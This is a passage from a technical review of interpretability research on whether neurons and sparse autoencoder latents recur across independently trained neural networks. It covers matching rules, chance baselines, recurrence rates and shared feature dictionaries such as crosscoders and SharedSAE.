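When model B splits model A's French latent unevenly, best match from A pairs the French latent only with the part that has the largest share. Best match from B reveals the split, because every part is paired with the French latent. The mutual rule keeps only the largest part. One-to-one assignment can give the French latent only one partner, and it may then have to pair the other parts with unrelated units. Li and colleagues suspected something like this in their image classifiers, where one-to-one partners were often much worse than best matches when the two rules disagreed. They reasoned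 that if one network covers human faces with six units and another with five, the sixth unit will end up with an almost unrelated partner.

Lan and colleagues discard pairs in which several latents share a partner, which leaves cleaner pairs but hides cases where one model splits a feature into several. *Rosetta Neurons* matches the image generator with itself and groups neurons that are each other's near neighbours, so that several neurons for "face" count as one concept.

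Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow a latent to be matched to several latents in different proportions. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared activation. An optimal transport algorithm then distributes the weights of one SAE's latents over the latents of the other, minimizing the total dissimilarity between matched latents, weighted by the amount moved. In the French example, each partial latent receives the fraction mᵢ/m.

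The method also describes absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a general latent represented. Suppose a second SAE's French latent doesn't activate on recipes because its recipe latent now represents the language as well. If recipes made up 20% of the original French latent's weight, 80% of that weight goes to the reduced French latent and 20% to the recipe latent. These fractions are exact only if no other latents receive any of the weight, and in a full dictionary thousands of others could.

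### How high would unrelated units score?

The best of 98,304 correlations will be fairly high even if none of the candidates is related to the unit being matched. Researchers therefore repeat the search under conditions where real matches shouldn't exist.

Gurnee and colleagues did this by rotating neurons. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a matrix of random numbers, which approximately rotates the activation space, and searched the resulting mixtures for the best match. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average difference between the two searches:

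excess(i) = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

M is the set of other models, |M| is their number, ρ(i, j) is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄(i, j) is the correlation with the rotated version. A neuron whose best correlations average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with rotated ones has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but noted that this threshold has no principled basis.

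The rotated layer contains the same information as the original and the same number of candidate matches. A neuron with a high excess therefore matches a single neuron in the other model, rather than information spread across that model's layer. A low excess doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature, because the feature may lie along a direction that doesn't correspond to a single neuron.

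The baseline is also easier to beat for some neurons than for others. A mixture of thousands of neurons tends to have a bell-shaped distribution of activations, but the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to be universal are usually inactive, with occasional strong peaks. A neuron that is active on 1% of tokens, always equally strongly, cannot have a correlation above about 0.27 with a normally distributed profile, so its baseline is low partly because the two distributions have different shapes.

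Shuffling the inputs avoids this problem. Dravid and colleagues randomly reordered one model's positions before computing correlations, so each neuron kept all its values but no longer lined up with the other model. The mutual rule then produced only about 20 to 100 pairs per comparison, with no consistent increase in larger models. It produces some pairs in any data because it sets no minimum correlation, so the highest-scoring pair in the table always qualifies. The shuffle rules out the distributions of activations and the number of candidates as explanations for the matches. It is a weak test for any single pair, since two units can pass if their responses have anything in common, as the fur and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues worried about easily would.

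Ognev and colleagues used a stricter shuffle for the latents of a dictionary shared by four language models. They kept the positions fixed and randomly swapped latents with others that were active about equally often. This tests whether two latents correlate only because both are often active. In 100 shuffles, chance correlations were around 0. They also matched the raw coordinates of the models' residual streams, without any SAE, and the median best correlation was only 0.14 in absolute value.

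A third possibility is that the architecture and the inputs produce matches without any learning. To check this, Dravid and colleagues compared untrained networks. The mutual rule found only 51 to 143 pairs between two untrained seeds of Pythia, in networks that ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 neurons.

This check is especially important for SAE latents, because SAEs trained on random networks also learn interpretable latents, many of which respond to a single token. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a Pythia-70m with randomised weights to SAEs trained on the original, and only about 1% of pairs passed their filters. This comparison doesn't show how well SAEs trained on two random networks would match each other, and such SAEs might well share single-token latents.

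Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared SAE latents in Pythia with those in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The average best correlation was 0.74. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81, which is a more realistic upper limit for the comparison than 1.

### Rare units, punctuation and the choice of corpus

A unit that is active on very few tokens can get a perfect score by chance. Lan and colleagues compared two Gemma models using SAEs with 16,384 latents each and a sample of 22,500 tokens. If every latent were active on exactly one of those tokens, chosen at random, just over half of the latents in the first SAE would have at least one partner in the second with a correlation of exactly 1. Real latents vary widely in how often they are active, so the actual problem is smaller, but a sample of this size gives little evidence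 about the rarest ones. Ognev and colleagues score a latent only if it is active at least 10 times in both models.

A single extreme response can have a similar effect. Suppose two units both have an activation of 10 on one token, and each has an activation of 1 on ten other tokens where the other unit's activation is 0. In a large sample their correlation is about 0.91, but they share only one of the 21 tokens that activate either unit, so their Jaccard overlap is about 0.05. Extreme activations do occur, often at the first token of a text. In Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found activation vectors up to ten times as long as the median, and they excluded any vector more than twice the median length when training their dictionary.

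The Jaccard overlap has the opposite weakness, because units that are active on many tokens can overlap substantially by chance. Two independent units that are each active on a fraction p of tokens have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p). For p = 1/2 that is 1/3, the same as for units a and d above. For p = 0.001 it is 0.0005. An overlap of 1/3 is therefore strong evidence of a match only when the units are rarely active, and it is meaningless for very common units. Shuffling among latents that are active about equally often, as Ognev and colleagues did, would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

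Punctuation causes a different kind of error, because a language model may collect information about a sentence at the punctuation mark that ends it. In an example from Lan and colleagues, one latent is most active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and another on the one in "that cat ate!" The first may respond to names and the second to food, but they could look alike in a small sample with few exclamation marks. Lan and colleagues therefore drop every pair in which either latent's top five tokens include punctuation, a space, a line break or padding, and they require the two latents to share at least one of their top five tokens.

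These filters also remove good matches. Wang and colleagues found that latents with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to individual tokens, including punctuation marks. Requiring a shared top token also selects for agreement, so the remaining pairs are bound to look more alike than the full set.

More abstract latents have lower correlations. In pairs that Wang and colleagues inspected by hand, latents for complex themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two paired latents could respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. A fixed threshold therefore excludes more abstract latents than simple token detectors, and the resulting list of matches may contain fewer abstract features than the two models share.

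Finally, every score depends on the corpus, so the same two units can have different correlations on different text. Suppose one unit responds equally to all French text and another responds equally to all text in Romance languages. If 5% of the corpus is French and it contains no other Romance language, their correlation is 1. If the corpus is 5% French and 5% Spanish, the correlation is 0.69. With 1% French and 9% Spanish, it is 0.30.

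Suvorikova and colleagues define their scores relative to a stated distribution of inputs and compute them separately for different kinds of text. Lan and colleagues found similar results when they replaced OpenWebText with another corpus, RedPajama. Both corpora consist largely of web pages, so this result doesn't show whether the matches would hold on other kinds of text.

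## How many features recur in independently trained models?

Estimates of the share that recurs are as low as about 1% for neurons and far higher for SAE latents. Much of the difference comes from which units each study compared and how it defined a match.

### Early comparisons of neurons

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared four independently trained networks that shared an architecture based on AlexNet and classified ImageNet photographs with similar accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For the 96 units in each network's first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably, while rarer ones appear in one network and not in another. Some units without a good individual match belonged to small groups that could span the same low-dimensional subspace as a group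 in another network, although the individual units pointed in different directions within it.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar search on GPT-2 in 2024. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5 with the four other seeds. The rate in GPT2-small was 4.16%, which they found surprising. That is about 1,530 of its 36,864 neurons, more than in the larger model.

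The neurons that passed had similarly strong matches in all four of the other models, so a lucky choice of seed doesn't explain why they passed. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found its best correlation in each of those models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over those that passed. The neurons that passed were usually easy to describe. For example, one responds to medical text, and another responds whenever the previous token contains a comma.

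These rates miss any shared feature that lacks its own neuron in either model.

### SAE latents in two architectures

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared SAE latents from Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those from a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state instead. Both models were trained on the Pile and split text into the same tokens. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer, which made 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text and looked for each Pythia latent's best match in any layer of Mamba.

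On average, Pythia's latents had a correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba, but more than 30% had a match above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared the two models' neurons directly. Matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

The average was 0.76 against a Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.81 against a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. Retraining only the SAEs therefore accounts for 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect correlation, a new seed for the language model accounts for another 0.05, and the change of architecture adds 0.02. Averages of best correlations don't strictly add up in this way, but most of the shortfall clearly appears even when the language model is unchanged.

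### Why complex features score lower

Latents for complex themes usually scored only 0.3 to 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, and differences in activation strength alone can produce scores this low.

Suppose two latents both respond to legal disputes and are active on exactly the same small fraction p of tokens. One is strongest on contracts and the other on criminal trials, and their strengths on any given token are unrelated. On the tokens where they are active, each has mean activation m and standard deviation s. Over the whole sample, the product of their activations averages pm², and the square of each activation averages p(m² + s²). Because p is small, subtracting the means changes almost nothing, so the correlation is about

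ρ ≈ m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

A latent that detects one token may have nearly the same activation every time. With s/m = 0.1, the formula gives a correlation of 0.99. A theme latent's activation varies much more from example to example, and as s/m rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.31. This is close to the range Wang and colleagues reported for complex themes, even though the two latents in the example are active on identical tokens. In real pairs, the latents are also active on some different tokens, which lowers the correlation further.

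Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each Pythia latent from 1 to 5, based on the latent's ten strongest examples. Simpler latents tended to have higher best correlations, both in Mamba and in the other Pythia seed. The relationship was weaker for a second SAE on the same model. That fits the explanation above, because two SAEs on one model take the same activations as input, so latents with the same direction will also have largely similar activation strengths. GPT-4o could not identify a single meaning for most latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2.

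A raw correlation thus reflects both how well a feature recurs and how complex it is. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's score in the other Pythia seed from its score in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Most features that recur in a model with a different seed apparently also recur in one with a different architecture, at least when both models are small and trained on the same text. They repeated the comparison with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, and drew the same conclusion.

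### Do larger models share more neurons?

In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues reported how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They paired language models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ran each pair on about 10 million tokens and counted the neurons that were each other's best match. The models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The counts closely followed a power law,

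R = c·x^α

where R is the number of matched pairs, x is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c depends on the pair of families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million multiplies the total by 50 but the number of matched neurons by only 7 to 15, so their share falls to between a seventh and a third of its original value.

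Model families also differ in their training data and methods, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the count with pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds. All of these models were trained on the same amount of text.

| Pythia model | Neurons | Pairs before training | Pairs after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
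| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

In the trained models, the number of matched pairs grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.68. In the untrained models, the count barely depended on size, so the growth isn't just a result of larger models having more candidates. But more training doesn't always produce more matches. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the two 410M models had 9,770 pairs, nearly twice as many as at the end of training.

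Dravid and colleagues explain the sublinear growth as a problem of limited capacity. In their model, a network has more features than neurons and has to decide which ones to represent cleanly. They rank the features by importance, so that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature also has an isolation score sᵣ. To compute it, one takes the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divides the part of the neuron's variance that comes from the feature by the part that comes from everything else. The network chooses the isolation scores to maximise

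Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ)

while keeping their sum below a budget proportional to the number of neurons N. The logarithm means that cleaning up a messy feature helps more than further cleaning up one that is already clean.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. The value of extra isolation for feature r is r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ), and setting this equal across features gives

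sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for ranks up to a cutoff r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding up these scores shows that the total grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the budget is proportional to N, the cutoff grows as N^(1/β). The model assumes that two networks rank features alike and that a neuron finds its counterpart once its feature's isolation passes a threshold. The number of matched neurons then also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N.

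With β = 2 and a threshold of 3, for example, if the cutoff is at rank 100, the top 50 features have matches. Making the network about four times as large moves the cutoff to rank 200, so the top 100 features have matches and the isolation of the feature at rank 50 rises from 3 to 15. Larger networks should therefore have more shared neurons, and the neurons that were already shared should become more selective. Most of the added neurons represent mixtures of less important features, which each network may combine differently.

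Several measurements agree with this prediction. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's effect on the output is on a few tokens. As models grew, the average concentration rose for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. The examples that most strongly activated matched neurons also shifted towards code and mathematics. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether these shared a single visual feature. As models grew, the answer was yes more often for matched neurons and less often for unmatched ones.

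One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors or omissions. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. This comparison is a single hand-picked example.

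The capacity model explains why growth is sublinear if importance falls off in this way, but not why the exponent has the value it does. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require β to be between about 1.4 and 2, and the model takes β as given. The falling share applies only to neurons, and features spread over many neurons may recur just as often.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided neurons altogether. They started from the similarities that each model induces among a fixed set of 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For every pair of images i and j, they took the activations zᵢ and zⱼ in the model's second-to-last layer and computed

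Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for images with identical activations and falls towards 0 as the activations move apart, at a rate set by σ. They then looked for a table W with one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries that makes WWᵀ as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its entries are how strongly each image belongs to it.

Suppose there are four images, two of dogs and two of chairs, and a model gives similarity 1 within each kind and 0 between kinds. Two columns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), reproduce the similarity matrix exactly, and we can call them "dog" and "chair". Rotating the columns by 45 degrees would also reproduce the matrix, but it would make some entries negative, so the non-negativity constraint excludes it.

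Columns from different models cover the same images in the same order, so one can compare them directly. Mahner and colleagues paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. They scored each pair by its squared cosine similarity and corrected for the agreement that shuffled images would produce. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 models.

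The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. These scores look low partly because they are squared, which turns a cosine of 0.73 into 0.53. A perfect score was also not achievable, because independent runs on the same model agreed with a median of 0.84. The most universal dimensions thus reached 64% of what the method could achieve. Untrained networks scored near zero.

Mahner and colleagues then showed online participants the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Participants found no common object or visual property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they saw a shared kind of object, either alone or together with a similar appearance. The ratings are somewhat noisy, with a median agreement of 0.67 between a rater and the majority, but noise of that size could not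 produce such a large difference. A measure that doesn't depend on raters gave a consistent result. About 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while about 71% in the least universal tenth was between different photographs of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues found that simple features match best, while Mahner and colleagues found the best matches for concepts such as animals or food. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in design. Mahner and colleagues describe each model with only 50 dimensions, which have to be broad, and they use images of everyday objects and a layer close to the output. Wang and colleagues use a dictionary of 24,576 latents, which has room for thousands of detectors of single tokens.

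Mahner and colleagues found no correlation between a model's average universality and its size or accuracy. Since every model had exactly 50 dimensions, this doesn't contradict the growth in the number of shared neurons that Dravid and colleagues observed. Mahner and colleagues also conclude that differences in architecture, training objective and training data do not explain universality, but their results for objective and data warrant more caution. Several of the comparisons involved only 9 to 12 models, too few to rule out moderate effects. Networks trained on narrow tasks such as removing noise or estimating depth had average scores of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of otherwise identical networks trained on varied objects. Even if no single choice of method explains universality, training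 on a broad range of objects seems to matter.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the tool?

Every recurrence rate for SAE latents can be affected by variation in the SAEs' own training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated this source of error by training several SAEs on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the SAEs' starting weights. Because these SAEs all read the same activation space, their latents' directions can be compared directly. They counted a latent as shared if two one-to-one matchings, one by encoder direction and one by decoder direction, gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

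Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Adding more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

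Two SAEs trained on the same network can differ this much, so a missing match between two networks is weak evidence that one of them lacks the feature. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Wang and colleagues used the penalty, which may partly explain why their latents matched fairly well between SAE seeds. They also measured correlations between activations rather than angles between directions, so their 0.81 can't be compared directly with the 42%.

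Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. The cosine threshold was again 0.7, but they compared only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Of all latents, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the main experiment, still left about 8% of latents unstable. SAEs with the activation penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately (explained variance of 0.83 compared with 0.89).

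An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of the second case, with 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 had directions that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover the plane. A few directions spread around the plane can reconstruct any mixture of the 20 features, and the same directions rotated together by a few degrees work about as well. Which set an SAE learns depends on its starting weights.

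The unstable latents in GPT-2 partly fit this pattern. They occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE describe the unstable latents in another well. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in neurons in 2015, where the subspaces were shared but the individual directions differed. But the evidence is weaker for GPT-2 than for the artificial example, because the unstable latents take up about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and knowing such a large subspace reveals little about any one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues present basis ambiguity as one mechanism that can produce instability, and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

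Their unstable latents were mostly rare and tied to surface form, such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This seems to conflict with the finding that simple features match best. Both findings may hold because "simple" covers two groups. In GPT-2, latents for whole words or tight clusters of synonyms were often stable, while latents for fragments often were not. The studies also measured different things, and two latents with different directions can still be active on mostly the same tokens.

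When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared consistently in other SAEs. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which description scores did not.

### What a recurrence rate measures

Four of these studies report a rate for Pythia-160M, and the results differ by a factor of more than 30.

| Study | Comparison | Requirement for a match | Share of units |
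|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons, other seeds | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.26% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Neurons, one other seed | Each is the other's best match | 8.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SAE latents, Mamba | Best correlation above 0.95 | Over 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE latents, second SAE on the same model | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |

The first two rows cover the same kind of unit in the same architecture, but their percentages differ by a factor of almost seven because they use different rules for accepting a match. The third percentage is higher than both, even though it comes from comparing two architectures, and the fourth involves only one language model. Each percentage is the share of the units one method divides the network into that pass one test against one set of other models on one sample of inputs, so none of them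 estimates the share of Pythia's features that other models have.

The average correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba is high, given that two SAEs on the same network reach only 0.81. The rates for neurons are better read as a minimum, because they count only features that each network represents with a single neuron.

A rate also gives every unit the same weight. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents barely affected the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Weighting latents by importance would therefore show more overlap between those SAEs than counting them does. Weighting would not increase the overlap in the vision models, where Mahner and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to its model's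 similarity matrix. The dimensions that other models lack are therefore not negligible.

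## Can several models share one dictionary of features?

Two SAEs trained on the same network may share fewer than half of their latents. When researchers match latents between SAEs from two different networks, they therefore can't easily separate differences between the networks from chance differences between SAE training runs. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has a direction in every model and should represent the same feature in all of them, so no matching is needed. But a dictionary trained to be shared will look shared to some extent even if the models have little in common, and researchers need separate tests to measure this effect.

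### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They built the crosscoder to follow features through the layers of one model and then applied it to pairs of models. It is an SAE with several inputs and outputs. If aₘ(x) is the activation of model m on input x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(Σₘ Eₘaₘ(x) + c)

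âₘ(x) = Dₘf(x) + bₘ

Each model has its own encoder matrix Eₘ, decoder matrix Dₘ and offset bₘ, so the models can have different widths. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single list of latent activations f(x), and every decoder works from that list. Training minimises

Σₘ ‖aₘ − âₘ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

where dᵢᵐ is latent i's direction in model m (column i of Dₘ) and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

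A latent has one activation per input but a separate direction in each model. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature therefore counts as the same wherever it is active on the same data points, even if its direction changes. In their 18-layer test model, most latents' directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even across layers where the latent remained strong.

Some latents matter more to one model than to another. For two models A and B, the usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

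Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A latent whose directions have length 3 in both models has a relative norm of 0.5 and counts as shared. With length 4 in model A and 1 in model B, the value is 0.8. With lengths 4 and 0 it is 1, meaning the latent contributes nothing to model B. The measure only makes sense if the two models' activations have a similar scale. Doubling all of A's activations would double the length of A's directions and raise the first latent's relative norm from 0.5 to 0.67.

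The penalty in the loss affects how many latents come out as shared. Suppose a feature needs a direction of length 1 in each of two models. At an activation of 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two model-specific latents have a penalty of 1 each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor merging them. If it used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, instead of the sum of their lengths, the shared latent would have a lower penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

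Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both penalties on two layers of Pythia-1.4B. With the sum of lengths and a weak penalty, 28% of latents had a relative norm below 0.1 or above 0.9, but activations were not very sparse, with about 2,700 of the 8,192 latents active on each token. With a stronger penalty, about 63 were active on each token, and 1% of latents had relative norms in those ranges. No latents did with the joint length at any setting, or in TopK crosscoders, which use neither penalty. The number of model-specific latents therefore depends partly on the loss function and can't be read as a count of differences between models.

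A crosscoder also can't show whether a latent responds similarly in two models, because it computes a single response profile for each latent from both models together.

### A separate encoder for each model

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by computing the latents from one model at a time. At each training step they pick a model i at random and encode its activations, keeping only the K largest latents:

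z = TopK(Eᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))

Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activations from z, and the errors are summed. If model i is a classifier, for example, its latents must also predict an image-text model's activations on the same picture. That step updates only model i's encoder and decoder, which saves memory. After training, any one model is enough to compute the latents.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Its latents included ones for colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. One can also generate an image for each model that activates the same latent as strongly as possible, and compare the images. Thasarathan and colleagues report that the more universal latents were more important, whereas Mahner and colleagues found no such relationship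 for dimensions extracted from each vision model separately. The training may contribute to the difference, because a latent that helps to reconstruct the activations of all three models lowers three errors.

*SPARC* (2025) also gives each model its own encoder and decoder, but it selects the active latents jointly. It scales every activation vector to length 1, encodes each model's vector, sums each latent's activations across models and keeps the K latents with the largest sums. Each model then uses its own activations for those latents. Unlike a crosscoder, SPARC therefore has a separate response profile for each model, though all the profiles depend on the joint selection of latents. The loss includes cross-reconstruction, which means predicting one model's activations from another's latents.

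### How SharedSAE works

In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues combined these ideas in SharedSAE. They trained it on four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. They used 3.9 million positions in educational web text as training data. Because the models split words differently, they aligned the positions by windows of matching text.

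At each position, every model's encoder produces its own list of latent activations:

fₘ = ReLU(Eₘ(aₘ − bₘ) + c)

The next step is to choose the active latents. The typical length of an activation vector differs between these models by three orders of magnitude, so simply adding up the lists would let one model decide. SharedSAE divides each list by its length first:

I = TopK(Σₘ fₘ / ‖fₘ‖)

Suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent may be active. The first model's list is (0, 4, 3) and the second's is (800, 600, 0). The plain sum is (800, 604, 3), so latent 1 is selected even though its value in the first model is 0. After each list is divided by its length, 5 and 1,000 respectively, the lists are (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their sum is (0.8, 1.4, 0.6), so latent 2 is selected because its value is high in both models. In an earlier version without this division,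 Gemma contributed 93% of the total. With the division, each model contributed about a quarter.

The division affects only the selection. For the reconstruction, each model keeps the original activations of the selected latents and sets the rest to zero. Each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from its own latents and also from each of the other models' latents, rescaled to correct for the difference in size. This cross-reconstruction makes a latent's number stand for the same feature in every model. Without it, latent 17 could stand for French in one model and recipes in another, as long as the joint selection worked for both.

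In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, in which a researcher studies one model without running the other three. When Ognev and colleagues trained an earlier version without these steps, Gemma's reconstruction score when selecting alone was 0.155, compared with 0.727 when they were included.

### How well the shared dictionary reconstructs each model

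On held-out text, SharedSAE reached an average explained variance of 0.803 with latents selected separately for each model. Four dedicated SAEs, one per model, reached 0.831, so sharing reduced explained variance by about 3%. Sharing also had little effect on the models' predictions. Ognev and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much of its next-word accuracy remained, on a scale where 0 is the result of using the mean activation and 1 is the intact model. SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the dedicated SAEs 0.963. The shared dictionary has as many parameters as the four SAEs together, but researchers need to interpret only 32,768 latents instead of four times as many.

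Ognev and colleagues also trained the older methods on the same data:

| Dictionary | Explained variance, joint selection | Explained variance, each model alone | Gemma alone | Median correlation between models, each alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | – | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.43 (best match) |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.00 |

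The last column shows the correlation between the same latent's activations in two models or, for the dedicated SAEs, between the activations of each latent and its best match. SharedSAE's correlation is 1.8 times that of the dedicated SAEs. The other two methods come from work on images and may do better in the settings they were designed for. Their correlations are also from shorter training runs than their explained variance. SPARC's explained variance is somewhat inflated because the evaluation used each activation's true length to undo SPARC's scaling. With a fixed length per model, its averages were 0.643 and 0.490.

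### Does training produce the sharing?

The main objection to these results is that the training setup itself can create the agreement between models. Under joint selection, the same latents are available in every model at each position, and all the others are zero in every model. A latent will then look shared even if its strength differs between models. As in the earlier example of two latents for legal disputes, the correlation can be 0.80 when the latents are active on the same tokens but their strengths are unrelated. The median under joint selection was 0.90 for SharedSAE and 0.94 for SPARC, so much of both figures could come from the selection.

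SPARC's results support this. When each model selects latents alone, SPARC's median correlation drops from 0.94 to 0, and its explained variance for Gemma drops from 0.631 to 0.251. However, the median of zero understates the agreement between models. On a typical token, all four models still have 49 of their 128 selected latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma selects only 7,719 different latents across all tokens, while OLMo selects 31,097. In pairs that include Gemma, the comparison is limited to this small core of frequently used latents, and the median correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. In the other pairs, thousands of rarely active latents outnumber the core and bring the median down to zero. About a quarter of SPARC's dictionary is measurably shared, while the rest has the same numbering in every model but no detectable agreement.

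Letting each model select alone removes the artificial overlap, but SharedSAE was also trained for this test. Single-model selection made up half of its training, and cross-reconstruction rewards encoders that agree. When Ognev and colleagues dropped cross-reconstruction from an earlier version, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a latent's 50 strongest positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. The factor of 1.8 therefore compares a dictionary that was trained to agree with SAEs that were not, so it doesn't mean that the models have 1.8 times as much in common as matching had suggested.

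The agreement is still evidence about the models, because it holds on text that the dictionary was not trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia. Each row of an encoder is a direction fitted to one model, and it could not track a feature on new text if that model's activations didn't contain the information. The result is therefore good evidence that all four models encode the features in a form that a linear encoder can extract. It is much weaker evidence that an SAE trained on each model alone would have learned the same latents, and it doesn't show that the models use the features.

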